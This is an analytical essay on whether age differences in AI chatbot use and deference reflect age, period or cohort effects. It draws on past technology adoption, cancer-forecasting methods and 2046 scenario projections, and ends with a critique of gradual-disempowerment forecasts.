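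For a loss of skill to produce a cohort effect on reliance, it has to last and has to make people use AI more, or check it less, in later life. None of these experiments tested whether losing skill changes later reliance. Several also found harm among adults, including professional engineers. If AI weakens skills at any age, it produces a period effect on everyone who uses it. This becomes a cohort effect only if people who never learned a skill remain more dependent on AI than people who learned it and let it lapse.

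An employer could test whether an AI tool erodes skill by introducing it to different teams in random order, a design that *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes for AI that helps people check work. Researchers could then compare teams that have the tool with teams still waiting for it, and so separate lost skill from other changes over time, which a before-and-after comparison can't do. They would also need to record who had mastered the work before the tool arrived, and later test everyone without it.

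### Comparing people born a few days apart

Researchers cannot randomly assign birth years, but school entry rules sometimes approximate this. Where a cut-off date determines when children start school, those born just before it are a grade ahead of those born just after. If schools then introduce AI in particular grades, people of almost the same age will have different experiences of it.

Estonia's AI Leap programme began in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades, along with their teachers. Estonian children normally start school in the year they turn seven by 1 October. Someone born in late September 2007 was usually in the twelfth grade when the programme began and missed it, while someone born in early October was in the eleventh grade and took part. If the October group still used AI more at 30, age, calendar year and birth year could not explain the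 difference, because the two groups were born only days apart in the same year.

A difference between Estonian pupils born just before and just after the programme's cut-off date could arise because one group is among the oldest in its class and the other among the youngest. Researchers can check this by comparing pupils born just before and just after 1 October 2006, all of whom missed the programme, and subtracting any difference they find. Estonia had only about 40 births a day in those years, so including a month of births on either side of the date gives little more than 1,000 people in each group. A comparison of that size could easily miss a lasting difference of five percentage points.

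The twelfth-graders could also use ChatGPT on their own, so the comparison would measure the effect of official access and teaching, not the effect of growing up with AI. If the lessons teach pupils to check what they read, the programme could raise reliance while lowering deference.

Age limits on chatbots provide a weaker test of cohort effects. OpenAI requires users to be at least 13, so researchers could compare children just above and just below that age. The comparison would show whether the limit works, but the limit would hardly create a lasting gap between the two groups, because the younger children turn 13 a few weeks later. It may not hold many children back either, since many American children try a chatbot before 13.

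A newly imposed limit is more useful. In November 2025 Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations. People who were nearly 18 lost access for a few weeks, while 13-year-olds lost it for up to five years. If early habits last, those who were 13 at the time should use such companions less in their twenties than those who were 17 did at the same age. Conditions will have changed by then, so researchers would also need to compare them with people born in the same years in a country without the limit.

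## How earlier age gaps in technology and media turned out

It will take decades to see how the AI habits of today's young people develop. But several older technologies also began with a wide gap between young and old, and researchers have followed some of them long enough to see how that gap changed. Most older Americans eventually went online, young Americans stopped taking up newspapers, and teenagers gave up Facebook but kept using social media.

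### Older people and the internet

In 2000, 70 percent of Americans under 30 used the internet, compared with 14 percent of those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *Internet use by age*.

| Age | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 70 | 83 | 92 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| 30–49 | 61 | 79 | 85 | 95 | 98 | 99 |
| 50–64 | 46 | 66 | 74 | 82 | 96 | 98 |
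| 65 and over | 14 | 28 | 43 | 63 | 75 | 89 |
| Gap between youngest and oldest (points) | 56 | 55 | 49 | 34 | 24 | 10 |

Cohort replacement explains part of the rise in internet use among older people. Nearly everyone over 65 in 2026 was between 39 and 64 in 2000, when 61 percent of people aged 30 to 49 and 46 percent of those aged 50 to 64 were online. If none of them had started or stopped using the internet after 2000, use among over-65s would have risen from 14 percent to between 46 and 61 percent. It reached 89 percent, at least 28 points higher, and most of that difference must have come from people who took up the internet in middle age or later.

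Raichur, Ryan and colleagues (2020), in *Age-Cohort Differences in Longitudinal Associations Between the Rate of Internet Use*, analysed a panel survey of 15,703 Americans who were 51 or older in 2002. Internet use rose from 30 percent that year to 53 percent in 2016, although some of the rise may have come from non-users dying sooner. Use grew faster among the younger members, so the age gap widened even as older people went online. In Germany, internet access among people aged 40 to 85 rose from 29 percent in 2002 to 74 percent in 2014, according to *Towards bridging the grey digital divide*.

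The gap in internet use between Americans under 30 and those over 65 hardly narrowed from 2000 to 2010, when it was 49 percentage points. A forecaster in 2010 could easily have taken it for a permanent divide between generations. The gap in points later shrank, largely because nearly all young people were already online while older people were still catching up. Measured in odds, the gap may never have closed much. Under-30s had about 14 times the odds of over-65s of being online in 2000, 15 times in 2010 and 12 times in 2026, though the 2026 ratio could be anywhere from 8 to 25 because the under-30s' share is rounded to 99 percent.

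Part of the final catch-up may also be an artefact of a change in survey method. Pew surveyed people by phone until 2021 and by web and mail in 2023. Over those two years, use among over-65s jumped from 75 to 88 percent, after previously growing by about 3 points a year.

Aging did lead some people to stop using the internet. *From Online to Offline and Vice Versa*, a study of older Europeans, found that a considerable number stopped while others started. Retirement was associated with about 50 percent higher odds of stopping, and people whose health worsened were also more likely to stop. For most people, aging reduced internet use much less than the internet's steadily growing usefulness increased it.

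### Digital exclusion in China

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China*, tried to estimate how much aging itself keeps people offline. They used three national surveys of people aged 45 and over, carried out between 2010 and 2022, and counted anyone who did not use the internet as digitally excluded. Depending on the survey, 69 to 87 percent of responses met that definition.

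Their main model treats cohort as the only random effect, and Zhang and Ma acknowledge that such models can pull the cohort trend towards zero. As a check, they ran a bounding analysis on two of the surveys, the China Family Panel Studies and the Chinese General Social Survey, with three assumptions:

- exclusion rises with age;
- exclusion falls over calendar time;
- later-born people are less excluded than earlier-born people.

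The paper shows the bounds as shaded bands on graphs rather than as numbers. In both surveys, exclusion falls over the years and generally rises with age. Later cohorts are less excluded overall, and the improvement is sharper among people born after 1960. Zhang and Ma conclude that "aging itself remains a persistent barrier to digital participation".

The bounds support the finding about period much better than the one about aging. The odds ratios that Zhang and Ma publish for the China Family Panel Studies allow a rough calculation. On the log-odds scale, exclusion fell by about 0.3 a year at a fixed age and rose by about 0.1 per year of age within a survey. It therefore fell by about 0.2 a year within a cohort. Under the three assumptions, the slopes must then lie in these ranges:

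| Effect | Lowest slope | Highest slope |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 | 0.1 |
| Period | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Cohort | −0.1 | 0 |

Aging could account for all of the straight-line difference between older and younger people or for none of it. The lower limit on the age slope restates the first assumption. The second assumption adds nothing, because the first assumption and the fall within cohorts already imply a falling period trend. Zhang and Ma's own bounds use percentages, so their widths differ, but the same reasoning applies wherever exclusion fell within cohorts.

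One of Zhang and Ma's cohort findings is more reliable. People born in the early to mid-1950s were more excluded than people born just before or just after them, and no assumption about slopes could have produced that bend. Zhang and Ma attribute it mainly to the Cultural Revolution, which disrupted this group's schooling. If they are right, an event unrelated to computers left a cohort less likely to use the internet half a century later. Cohorts could also differ in their use of AI for reasons unrelated to growing up with it.

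The timing of the period effect is less certain. In the China Family Panel Studies, digital exclusion fell fastest between 2014 and 2016, but the survey also replaced its single question about internet use with separate questions about phones and computers in that period, which may explain some of the drop.

### Newspapers and the young people who never started

In a 1965 Gallup survey cited by Pew Research Center, 71 percent of Americans said they had read a newspaper the day before. By 2008 the share was 34 percent, according to Pew's *Newspapers Face a Challenging Calculus*.

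The best-known explanation for falling newspaper circulation is that older readers were dying and the young people who replaced them had never taken up the habit. It comes from Wolfram Peiser, a German media researcher who analysed surveys up to 1996. *Why Circulation Keeps Dropping* (Morton, 2002) summarises his figures. Among Americans aged 18 to 22, the share who read a paper every day fell from 47 percent in 1972 to 18 percent in 1996. Among those aged 73 to 77, it rose from 75 to 78 percent, so the gap between the two groups grew from 28 points to 60.

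Generational replacement explains only part of the decline in newspaper reading. Thurman and Fletcher (2019), in *Has Digital Distribution Rejuvenated Readership?*, report that Peiser attributed 56 percent of the American fall in daily reading to cohort effects, but only a third of the West German fall. The rest came from people who changed their habits. After 1996 the most loyal readers began to leave too. Pew Research Center found that between 1998 and 2008 the share who had read a newspaper the day before fell from 65 to 53 percent among people born before 1946, from 48 to 38 percent among Baby Boomers, and from 31 to 26 percent among Generation X.

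Martin Wattenberg, a political scientist, argues in *Is Voting for Young People?* that most people either acquire the newspaper habit by voting age or never do. He cites a panel in which 67 percent of those who read a paper every day in 1992 still did so in 1996, while only 13 percent of the others had started. But this means the gap in daily reading between the two groups shrank from 100 points to 54 in four years. If people kept stopping and starting at those rates, it would be about 5 points by 2012.

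Newspaper-reading habits probably last longer than the four-year panel suggests, because committed readers are less likely to lapse and people who missed one day in the survey week no longer counted as daily readers. Still, a four-year panel can't establish that a habit is lifelong, and neither will the first panels on AI use. By 2016, 40 percent of older Americans read a newspaper every day, compared with 3 percent of those under 25. The share among older Americans had been far higher in the 1970s.

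Reading also moved online, which makes the trend harder to interpret. Thurman and Fletcher added up the time British adults spent with eight national newspapers, in print and online. Between 1999/2000 and 2016, that time fell by 64 percent among people aged 18 to 34, 57 percent among those aged 35 to 54, and 14 percent among those 55 and over. Most of the young readers of 2000 were in the middle group by 2016. That group's total reading time was more than a third lower than the young group's had been in 2000, so the cohort had cut back as it aged.

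Young people still visited newspaper websites, but briefly. Print readers of a typical British paper each spent about 40 minutes a day reading it, while online users each spent 30 seconds, so most of the decline would not have shown up in a count of readers.

### Teenagers and Facebook

In 2014–15, 71 percent of American teenagers used Facebook. That share fell to 51 percent by 2018, according to a Pew survey reported by the World Economic Forum (2018), and to 31 percent by 2025, according to *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025). Adult use rose from 62 to 71 percent over the same decade, so teenagers went from 9 points ahead of adults to 40 points behind.

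U.S. teenagers stayed interested in social media. In 2025, about nine in ten used YouTube, and around six in ten or more used each of TikTok and Instagram. The share who said they were online almost constantly rose from 24 to 40 percent over the preceding decade.

Facebook's decline among teenagers has so far not worked its way up through the age groups as the decline of newspapers did. In 2026, Pew Research Center found that 69 percent of adults under 30 used Facebook, compared with 70 percent of all adults. Many of these young adults had been teenagers in years when only a third to a half of teenagers used it. Pew recruited its teenage and adult samples differently, and the adult figures don't single out the people who were teenagers in 2018. But the simplest explanation is that many joined Facebook, or came back to it, after they grew up. If so, low use among teenagers was partly an age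 effect, and a forecast that treated it as a lasting cohort effect would have been wrong within eight years.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Case | Gap at the start | Gap later | Change within cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet use | Under-30s 56 points ahead of over-65s (2000) | 10 points (2026) | Older cohorts took it up |
| Daily newspaper reading | Ages 73–77 28 points ahead of ages 18–22 (1972) | 60 points (1996) | Some decline, in every generation after 1998 |
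| Facebook use | Teenagers 9 points ahead of adults (2015) | 40 points behind (2025) | Use probably rose as teenagers became adults |

Older people had more to gain from the internet every year, as shops, banks and their own relatives moved there. A 20-year-old in 1996 had little such reason to start buying a newspaper, because television already supplied the headlines. Zhang and Ma point to two reasons for older people in China to go online, mobile payments and the health codes that people had to show on their phones during the pandemic. But need doesn't always increase use quickly. According to *Changes in Internet use patterns among older adults in England*, people over 50 were not significantly more likely to go online daily in summer 2020 than the same people had been before the pandemic.

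Learning a habit young mattered less than the newspaper case alone would suggest. Morton cites industry studies in which children of newspaper readers tended to become readers, while children of non-readers did not. But millions of people who grew up without the internet learned to use it after 50. Early experience seems to decide the outcome mainly when nothing later gives people a reason to change.

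Newspapers also had substitutes in television and the web, as Facebook did in Instagram and TikTok. Nothing has replaced the internet, partly because the word covers so much. Someone who moves from email to messaging, or from Facebook to TikTok, still counts as an internet user. A measure of a single product, however, can fall when people switch to another. By 2008, Americans born since 1977 were almost as likely to read a newspaper online as in print, so a question about print alone would have exaggerated how far they had abandoned newspapers. A question about ChatGPT alone could mislead in the same way, since its share of Slovenian AI users has already fallen while AI use as a whole grew.

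By these criteria, AI in general looks more like the internet than like newspapers or Facebook. It has many uses, older people could benefit from some of them, and no successor is in sight. The age patterns are also similar: 61 percent of the youngest group and 19 percent of the oldest used ChatGPT in 2026, compared with 70 and 14 percent for the internet in 2000. A reasonable first forecast is that the age gap in general AI use will stay wide for some years and then close, mostly because older people adopt it. Newspapers and Facebook are better guides for a single chatbot, or for one use such as emotional support.

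That expectation rests on only three cases, picked because they ended differently. With four possible explanations for three outcomes, almost any theory can be made to fit afterwards. The cases also skew towards technologies that became popular enough for pollsters to track for decades.

### Speed and changing capability

Generative AI has spread faster than personal computers and the internet did. In August 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed more than 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) reports that 39.4 percent had used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. That was nearly double the share who used personal computers three years after IBM launched its PC in 1981, and higher than the share who used the internet at a similar stage.

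Generative AI's lead over the PC comes from use at home. At work, 28 percent used generative AI, compared with 25 percent who used PCs after three years. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* describes the two as equally fast. PCs were also expensive, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free, so the comparison partly reflects the cost of starting. It also depends on the launch date chosen for the PC, since other companies sold personal computers before IBM did.

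Among workers under 40, 34 percent used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 17 percent of those 50 and over. But the survey included no one over 64, and the people who took longest to go online were older than that. Pew found that ChatGPT use among over-65s rose by nearly 6 percentage points a year between July 2023 and February 2026, about twice the average pace at which that age group took up the internet between 2000 and 2021. If this continues, the age gap could close in much less than the quarter-century it took with the internet.

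AI's capabilities are also changing quickly, which makes any single precedent less reliable. A daily newspaper served much the same purpose in 1996 as in 1972, so a reader's early habits still suited it decades later. Habits learned with a chatbot in 2023 may be of little use with the AI of 2040, and older people who saw no point in the early versions may want the later ones.

Even modest improvements can interrupt a generational trend. American newspaper reading held fairly steady between 1982 and 1991, although cohort replacement continued. Morton suggests that colour printing, better design and heavy promotion may have helped. These changes reached readers of all ages and offset cohort replacement for a time.

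### Satellite navigation and deference

All of these series measure use, so they are weak evidence about deference. The fact that 89 percent of older Americans are online does not show how many of them believe what they read there. Earlier media offered advice too, but an editorial or a problem page gave every reader the same opinion, and a search engine left people to choose among the results. A chatbot can give someone a single recommendation based on the details of their own illness, debts or marriage. Even if AI use followed the same path as internet use, older people could end up either more or less willing than younger people to accept such recommendations.

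Satellite navigation is closer in this respect. It chooses a route for a particular journey, and a driver who follows it without looking at a map or the road signs is deferring to it. Drivers can also rely on it so completely that their ability to navigate unaided fades or never develops. Schoolwork done with AI raises the same concern.

Satellite navigation gives much quicker feedback than most personal advice. A driver sent down a dead end finds out within minutes, and after a few hundred trips knows roughly when to trust the directions. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice to change pension funds or leave a partner may wait years to learn whether it was good, and never see how the alternative would have turned out. People could therefore come to trust navigation because they have repeatedly found it right, but trust a chatbot's personal advice only because it sounds sensible.

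None of the long series above records whether drivers of different ages follow wrong directions, so navigation suggests a possible mechanism but provides no age pattern to extrapolate. In the closest evidence, the earlier research, older people trusted automated systems and self-driving cars more than younger people did. Those comparisons can't separate age from cohort, but they are a reason to doubt that the groups slowest to adopt a technology are also the slowest to defer to it.

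Navigation could still provide a useful test, because people learn to drive at different ages. Researchers could put 40-year-olds in a driving simulator, give them some wrong directions, and compare those who learned to drive at 18, before most phones could give directions, with those who learned at 35. Both groups would have been born in the same year and tested in the same year, but only the early learners would have driven without help. People who learn late may differ in other ways, such as confidence or having grown up in a city, so the researchers would also need to compare how both groups respond to wrong advice on something unrelated to driving.

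## Building and judging a long-run forecast

Surveys can't show how much of the age gap in ChatGPT use is a cohort effect. Whether a forecaster needs to know this depends on which trends they expect to continue.

### When the identification problem harms a forecast

Suppose the latest survey took place in year T, and a forecaster wants to predict use at age a, h years later. If α, π and γ are again the age, period and cohort slopes, then:

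use = constant + α × a + π × (T + h) + γ × (T + h − a)

If all three trends continue, use at that age rises by (π + γ) × h. The surveys identify π + γ, at about 8.4 points a year, so the forecast is a rise of 168 points in twenty years whether the forecaster attributes the age gap to age or to cohort. That is impossible, so at least one trend has to slow.

Suppose conditions stop changing after year T, but each new birth cohort goes on differing from the last by the same amount. The period term stays at π × T, which leaves:

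use = today's use at the same age + γ × h

The forecast now depends on the cohort slope γ, which the surveys don't identify. If γ is between 0 and 0.8 points per birth year, it adds between 0 and 16 points to the forecast by 2046. Two forecasters whose cohort slopes differ by v will disagree by v × h points at a horizon of h years.

Kuang, Nielsen and Nielsen (2008), in *Forecasting with the age-period-cohort model and the extended chain-ladder model*, proved a general version of this result. A method of extending the period effect gives the same forecast under every reading of the data only if it has this form:

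future period effect = last value + h × last yearly change + a term that depends only on the bends

A straight line fitted to past period effects passes the test, and so does a random walk with drift, which adds the average past change each year. Holding the period effect at its last value fails the test because it removes a rise of 8.4 points a year under the age reading but only 7.6 under the cohort reading.

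Software can determine how a trend continues without the forecaster noticing. Smith and Wakefield (2016), in *A Review and Comparison of Age–Period–Cohort Models for Cancer Incidence*, explain that one common Bayesian prior, the first-order random walk, holds the last value, while the second-order version extends the last trend. If an analyst holds the period effect constant and continues the cohort trend, the forecast for 2046 depends on how the analyst split the slopes among age, period and cohort. With cohort left out of the model, the forecast equals today's use at a given age. It is higher by about 7 points with the intrinsic estimator, 12 with the random walk, 16 with age left out, and an absurd 61 with the orthogonal estimator.

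A forecast can pass the test and still be wrong, as the 168-point rise shows. There may also be good reasons to expect the period trend to stop. If so, the forecaster should state the cohort slope and give the result at both ends of its range.

### What cancer forecasters do

Cancer researchers have made forecasts of this kind for decades and have checked how accurate some of them were. *The future burden of cancer in England* (Møller, Fairley and colleagues, 2007) used cases registered from 1974 to 2003 to forecast the number in 2020. It projected the "drift", a trend it did not try to divide between period and cohort effects. To allow for trends weakening, it cut the drift by 25 percent in the second five years of the forecast, 50 percent in the third and 75 percent in the fourth. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Global burden and projections of cervical cancer* uses it to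 project deaths up to 2034.

Cutting the drift equally at every age implicitly treats much of it as a period effect. If the drift came entirely from differences between cohorts, people who are already adults would carry those differences into old age, and the trend at older ages would continue at full strength for decades.

Even with these cuts, forecast ChatGPT use grows very fast. The log-odds of use at a given age have risen by about 0.48 a year. With the cuts, they would rise by another 6 over twenty years, enough to take use among over-65s from 19 to 99 percent. That could happen, but the surveys cover too short a period to support forecasting it. Møller and colleagues had 30 years of records for a forecast of less than 20 years, while the ChatGPT surveys span less than three years.

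Even with long records, earlier cancer forecasts for the Nordic countries were typically 10 to 20 percent too high or too low. In Scotland, a fifth of the predicted numbers were wrong by more than 20 percent. Møller and colleagues mainly blame new period effects, which past rates can't predict. They left out confidence intervals, which would have been far too narrow because sampling error was tiny in so large a population. They also did not extend trends they thought were artefacts. For example, bladder cancer seemed to be falling sharply because of a change in how tumours were classified, so they held its rate constant. Trends that include the 2026 ChatGPT question need similar caution because its wording is new.

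Sometimes a forecaster can avoid extending the period trend. Fannon and Nielsen give the example of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. If age and cohort effects describe the data well enough, researchers can project the cohorts they have already observed into old age. This works for a disease that depends on past exposure, but it would work badly for ChatGPT use because most of the change so far has happened within cohorts.

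### ChatGPT use in 2046 if conditions stay the same

A forecast for a whole population also has to allow for changes in its age structure, which can hide changes in behaviour. Møller and colleagues expected about as many lung cancer cases among English men in 2020 as in 2001, because falling rates would reduce cases by 45 percent while a larger and older population would increase them by 45 percent.

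The U.S. Census Bureau's *Projected 5-Year Age Groups and Sex Composition of the Population* (2018) supplies the age structure for a projection of ChatGPT use. Interpolating between its figures for 2045 and 2050 gives 305 million American adults in 2046. About 27 percent of them will be 65 or over, up from 25 percent in 2026.

The table applies the 2026 rates from Pew Research Center to this population in two ways. In the first, rates stay with age, so 50-year-olds in 2046 use ChatGPT as much as 50-year-olds do now. In the second, rates stay with birth cohort, so people who were 30 to 49 in 2026 still have a rate of 55 percent when they are 50 to 69. The second version also assumes that people who turn 18 after 2026 have the 61 percent rate of today's under-30s.

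| Age in 2046 | Adults (millions) | Use if rates stay with age | Use if rates stay with cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55.6 | 61% | 61% |
| 30–49 | 96.9 | 55% | 61% |
| 50–64 | 69.3 | 37% | 55% |
| 65–69 | 19.1 | 19% | 55% |
| 70–84 | 47.0 | 19% | 37% |
| 85 and over | 17.3 | 19% | 19% |
| All adults | 305.1 | 42% | 53% |

The same calculation for 2026 gives 43 percent, close to the published 44 percent. If each age group keeps its current rate, population aging therefore lowers use by about one percentage point. If each cohort keeps its current rate as it ages, use rises by about 10 points in twenty years, far less than the 26-point rise between 2023 and 2026.

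People who turn 18 after 2026 will make up 31 percent of adults in 2046, so the forecast depends on what we assume about them. If each later birth year added 0.8 points, the top of the cohort range, about 74 percent of them would use ChatGPT, and the share among all adults would be 57 percent. If they turned against chatbots and only 30 percent used ChatGPT, the share among all adults would be 44 percent, the same as now, even though every older cohort had kept its habits.

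Errors in the population figures matter much less. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects that the number of Americans under 25 will fall every year for the next thirty years, a decline that the 2018 table did not include. But removing a tenth of the adults under 38 lowers both totals by about half a point at most. Newer Census projections summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Slower Population Growth, Economic Growth, and U.S. Fiscal Prospects* (2024) imply that about 28 percent of adults will be 65 or over in 2046, close to the 27 percent used here.

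### Adding changes in conditions

Conditions will not stay as they were in 2026, so the next table gives four scenarios, each of which multiplies the odds of use in every group by the same factor. In the reversal scenario the odds halve, perhaps because prices rise or governments restrict chatbots. In the saturation scenario they don't change. In the growth scenario they quadruple, about as much as they rose between 2023 and 2026. In the last scenario they rise twentyfold, which brings ChatGPT close to the internet's present reach.

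The table also covers emotional support, for which Gottfried and colleagues found rates of 20, 13, 4 and 2 percent from the youngest group to the oldest.

| Scenario for 2046 | ChatGPT, rates stay with age | ChatGPT, rates stay with cohort | Emotional support, rates stay with age | Emotional support, rates stay with cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 28% | 37% | 5% | 8% |
| Saturation | 42% | 53% | 9% | 14% |
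| Growth | 71% | 81% | 26% | 38% |
| Near-universal use | 92% | 95% | 57% | 72% |

For ChatGPT, the forecast depends far more on conditions than on the choice between age and cohort. Moving from reversal to near-universal use adds about 60 points, while moving from the age column to the cohort column adds at most 11. Under near-universal use, changing columns adds only 3 or 4 points, because cohorts have little room left to differ.

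Conditions also have the larger influence on the forecast for emotional support, but the choice between the age and cohort readings matters more than it does for ChatGPT. In the saturation scenario, the cohort reading gives over 50% more users than the age reading, or about 16 million more people. In the growth scenario, the gap widens to 12 points. The choice matters more because the relative age gap in emotional support is larger, so replacing older cohorts with younger ones makes more difference, and because the behaviour is rare enough to have plenty of room to grow.

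### Why generation matters more for deference

People can rely on a chatbot for emotional support without deferring to it, but forecasts of deference are just as sensitive to cohort effects. They also depend more on assumptions about age and cohort, because nobody has measured deference in the same way for long enough to estimate a period effect. Surveys of use, by contrast, show a large period effect that accounts for most of the recent change.

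Even the direction of change is uncertain. In the Japanese experiment with moral dilemmas, older participants reversed their judgement more often than students did. If aging explains that difference, today's students will become easier to persuade as they grow old. If it is a cohort difference, cohort replacement will make the population harder to persuade, even while its use of AI rises. A forecaster who projected deference from use would miss that possibility.

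Differences in deference could also have larger consequences. Even if almost everyone uses AI in 2046, it could matter a great deal whether 50-year-olds, who run many companies and public bodies, check its answers.

### Probabilities for each scenario

Giving each scenario a probability makes a forecast easier to test. The probabilities below are judgements, and each scenario represents the outcomes closest to it. ChatGPT may not exist in 2046, so the first column covers ChatGPT or whatever has replaced it.

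| Scenario | General chatbot use | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 5% | 15% |
| Saturation | 10% | 30% |
| Growth | 35% | 40% |
| Near-universal use | 50% | 15% |

Saturation is unlikely for general use because ChatGPT use rose by 9 to 14 points in every group over 30 in the latest year, and that growth would have to stop almost at once. Older people's adoption of the internet also shows that they will take up a general-purpose technology once they have enough reasons to. Reversal deserves some weight because more than 60 percent of adults in every age group told Gottfried and colleagues that AI is advancing too quickly, and governments could act on that concern. Among under-30s, 20 percent thought chatbots hurt their creativity, almost as many as the 25 percent who thought chatbots helped it.

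Use of AI for emotional support is harder to predict. There is no earlier survey to compare with, and companies or regulators could restrict this use without affecting others, as Character.AI did for people under 18.

Weighting the scenarios by these probabilities gives an average of 76 percent for general use if rates stay with age and 83 percent if they stay with cohort. For emotional support, the averages are 23 and 32 percent. Assuming rates stay with cohort raises the forecast by about a tenth for general use and about two-fifths for emotional support.

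Forecasters should also say in advance what would change their minds. The changes in this table are again judgements, and the probabilities of the other scenarios would fall or rise in proportion.

| By | Observation | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Pew repeats its 2026 question, and ChatGPT use rises by less than 3 points among people over 50 | Saturation in general use goes from 10 to 20 percent |
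| 2028 | Daily chatbot use among adults under 50 falls in two surveys running | Reversal in general use goes from 5 to 15 percent |
| 2030 | More than half of over-65s use a chatbot | Near-universal use goes from 50 to 70 percent |
| 2032 | Researchers repeat a 2027 test of wrong advice, and the people who were youngest in it yield as rarely as before while other ages change little | A lasting cohort effect on deference becomes more likely |
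| 2036 | People aged 50 to 64 have nearly half the under-30s' odds of seeking emotional support from a chatbot | A cohort effect on emotional support becomes more likely |

The 2036 test works because people who were 40 to 49 in 2026 will be in their fifties by then. Under unchanged conditions, about 10 percent of people aged 50 to 64 will use chatbots for emotional support if each cohort keeps its rate, compared with 4 percent if each age group does. Comparing the older group's odds of use with those of under-30s removes any change in conditions that affects both groups equally. The older group's odds will be nearly half those of under-30s in the cohort case and only a sixth in the age case.

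Older people could also reach the higher figure by taking up the habit late, which would be a period effect. A panel could distinguish this from a cohort effect. If most people in their fifties who confide in chatbots in 2036 already did so in 2026, they kept the habit rather than taking it up late.

### Forecasts of a changed humanity by 2035

Published warnings about people handing decisions to AI rarely separate age, period and cohort effects, even though their conclusions depend on assumptions about these effects. Readers can often tell which effect a forecast depends on from its deadline alone.

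The Imagining the Digital Future Center canvassed technology experts between December 2024 and February 2025 for *Being Human in 2035* (2025). About 250 to 260 experts answered each question. A majority expected "deep and meaningful" or "dramatic" change in people's native capacities and behaviours by 2035, according to Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human*. Many feared that AI would harm people's thinking and sense of purpose.

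Only about 15 percent of American adults in 2035 will have turned 18 since the canvass. Dramatic change across the population would therefore have to happen mainly among people who were already adults, so this is a forecast of a period effect. It could still come true even if today's young people turned out to be no different from their parents.

The forecast has other weaknesses. The canvass includes only experts who chose to answer, and 64 percent of those who gave their location were in North America. There is also no agreed way to measure in 2035 whether the change had been "deep and meaningful". The centre could reply that it aims to gather experts' reasoning, which a percentage would not capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI instead asks for numerical predictions with dates, which can be scored later.

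Experts can also share a worry but disagree about its causes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give judgements over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. Its 272 participants considered several risks, including people delegating key decisions to AI and losing control over their lives. One participant gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 5 percent with pragmatic safeguards. That estimate depends on policy, which affects people of all ages.

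Another participant held users mainly responsible and emphasized their AI literacy and critical thinking. On that view, age and cohort matter more. Learning to check AI at school could produce a cohort effect, while learning from years of mistakes will look like an age effect or an effect of experience.

### Does gradual disempowerment need a generational effect?

Much of the debate about longer horizons starts from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, which argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many small advances in AI. Institutions serve human interests partly because they need people to work, think and take part. As AI replaces that contribution, institutions have less reason to respond to people, and formal controls such as elections may weaken too.

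This is a period effect that works through institutions. A 70-year-old who never uses a chatbot would lose influence along with a 20-year-old who uses one every hour. The argument doesn't depend on a cohort effect, or even on personal deference, so evidence that young people check AI's answers would not refute it. A cohort effect could speed up the process if people who grew up with AI objected less to institutions that relied on it.

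*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this argument and a similar one by Kasirzadeh for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption. Both arguments therefore extend the period trend. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the loss of influence does not require any single transformative advance. That reply does not address the possibility of a long stall, although institutions could go on adopting existing systems during one. Kulveit and colleagues also do not treat the outcome as inevitable, since they call for regulation, international coordination and ways to strengthen human influence.

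Skills play a larger part in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which imagines the world around 2049. Each time an institution bypasses human judgement, its people become less able to exercise it, which makes further delegation look sensible. People eventually lose the expertise and standing to contest what AI systems decide, though they keep their votes and formal authority.

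Generational replacement could not be the main cause of expertise disappearing by 2049, because too many of today's adults will still be working. A 55-year-old official in that year will have been born in 1994 and was 28 when ChatGPT appeared. About 69 percent of American adults in 2046 were already adults in 2026. For expertise to disappear by 2049, many experienced people would have to lose their skills, or institutions would have to stop listening to them, and both would be period effects. A cohort effect could matter much more by 2070, when almost everyone of working age will have trained with AI available.

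Heavy deference would not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or take the decisions back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

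Cohort effects matter most for whether people could regain their influence. Experienced doctors or judges who have delegated their work can take it up again, perhaps badly at first. Once they have died, their successors would have the harder task of learning it from records or from the AI systems. But new cohorts can also reject the habits of the old, as Mannheim expected them to. Anyone who claims that the loss of influence is permanent therefore has to explain why no later generation could relearn the work or change the rules.

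### A checklist for judging a forecast

A reader who meets a claim such as "the generation growing up with AI will let it make their decisions" can ask:

1. What exactly will people be doing, and has anyone measured it at several ages? Figures for use say little about deference.
2. Which trends does the forecast extend, and which does it stop? If it stops the period trend, multiply the range for the cohort slope by the number of years to see how far the result could move.
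3. How many of the people it describes will have reached adulthood by then? If the answer is 15 percent, most of the change has to come from people who are already adults.
4. What does it assume about people who are still children or not yet born?
5. Would the conclusion survive if the whole age gap came from stage of life? If so, evidence about generations can neither save it nor sink it.
6. Could people take the decisions back, and who would still know how to make them?
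7. What result, by what date, would make the forecaster lower the probability?
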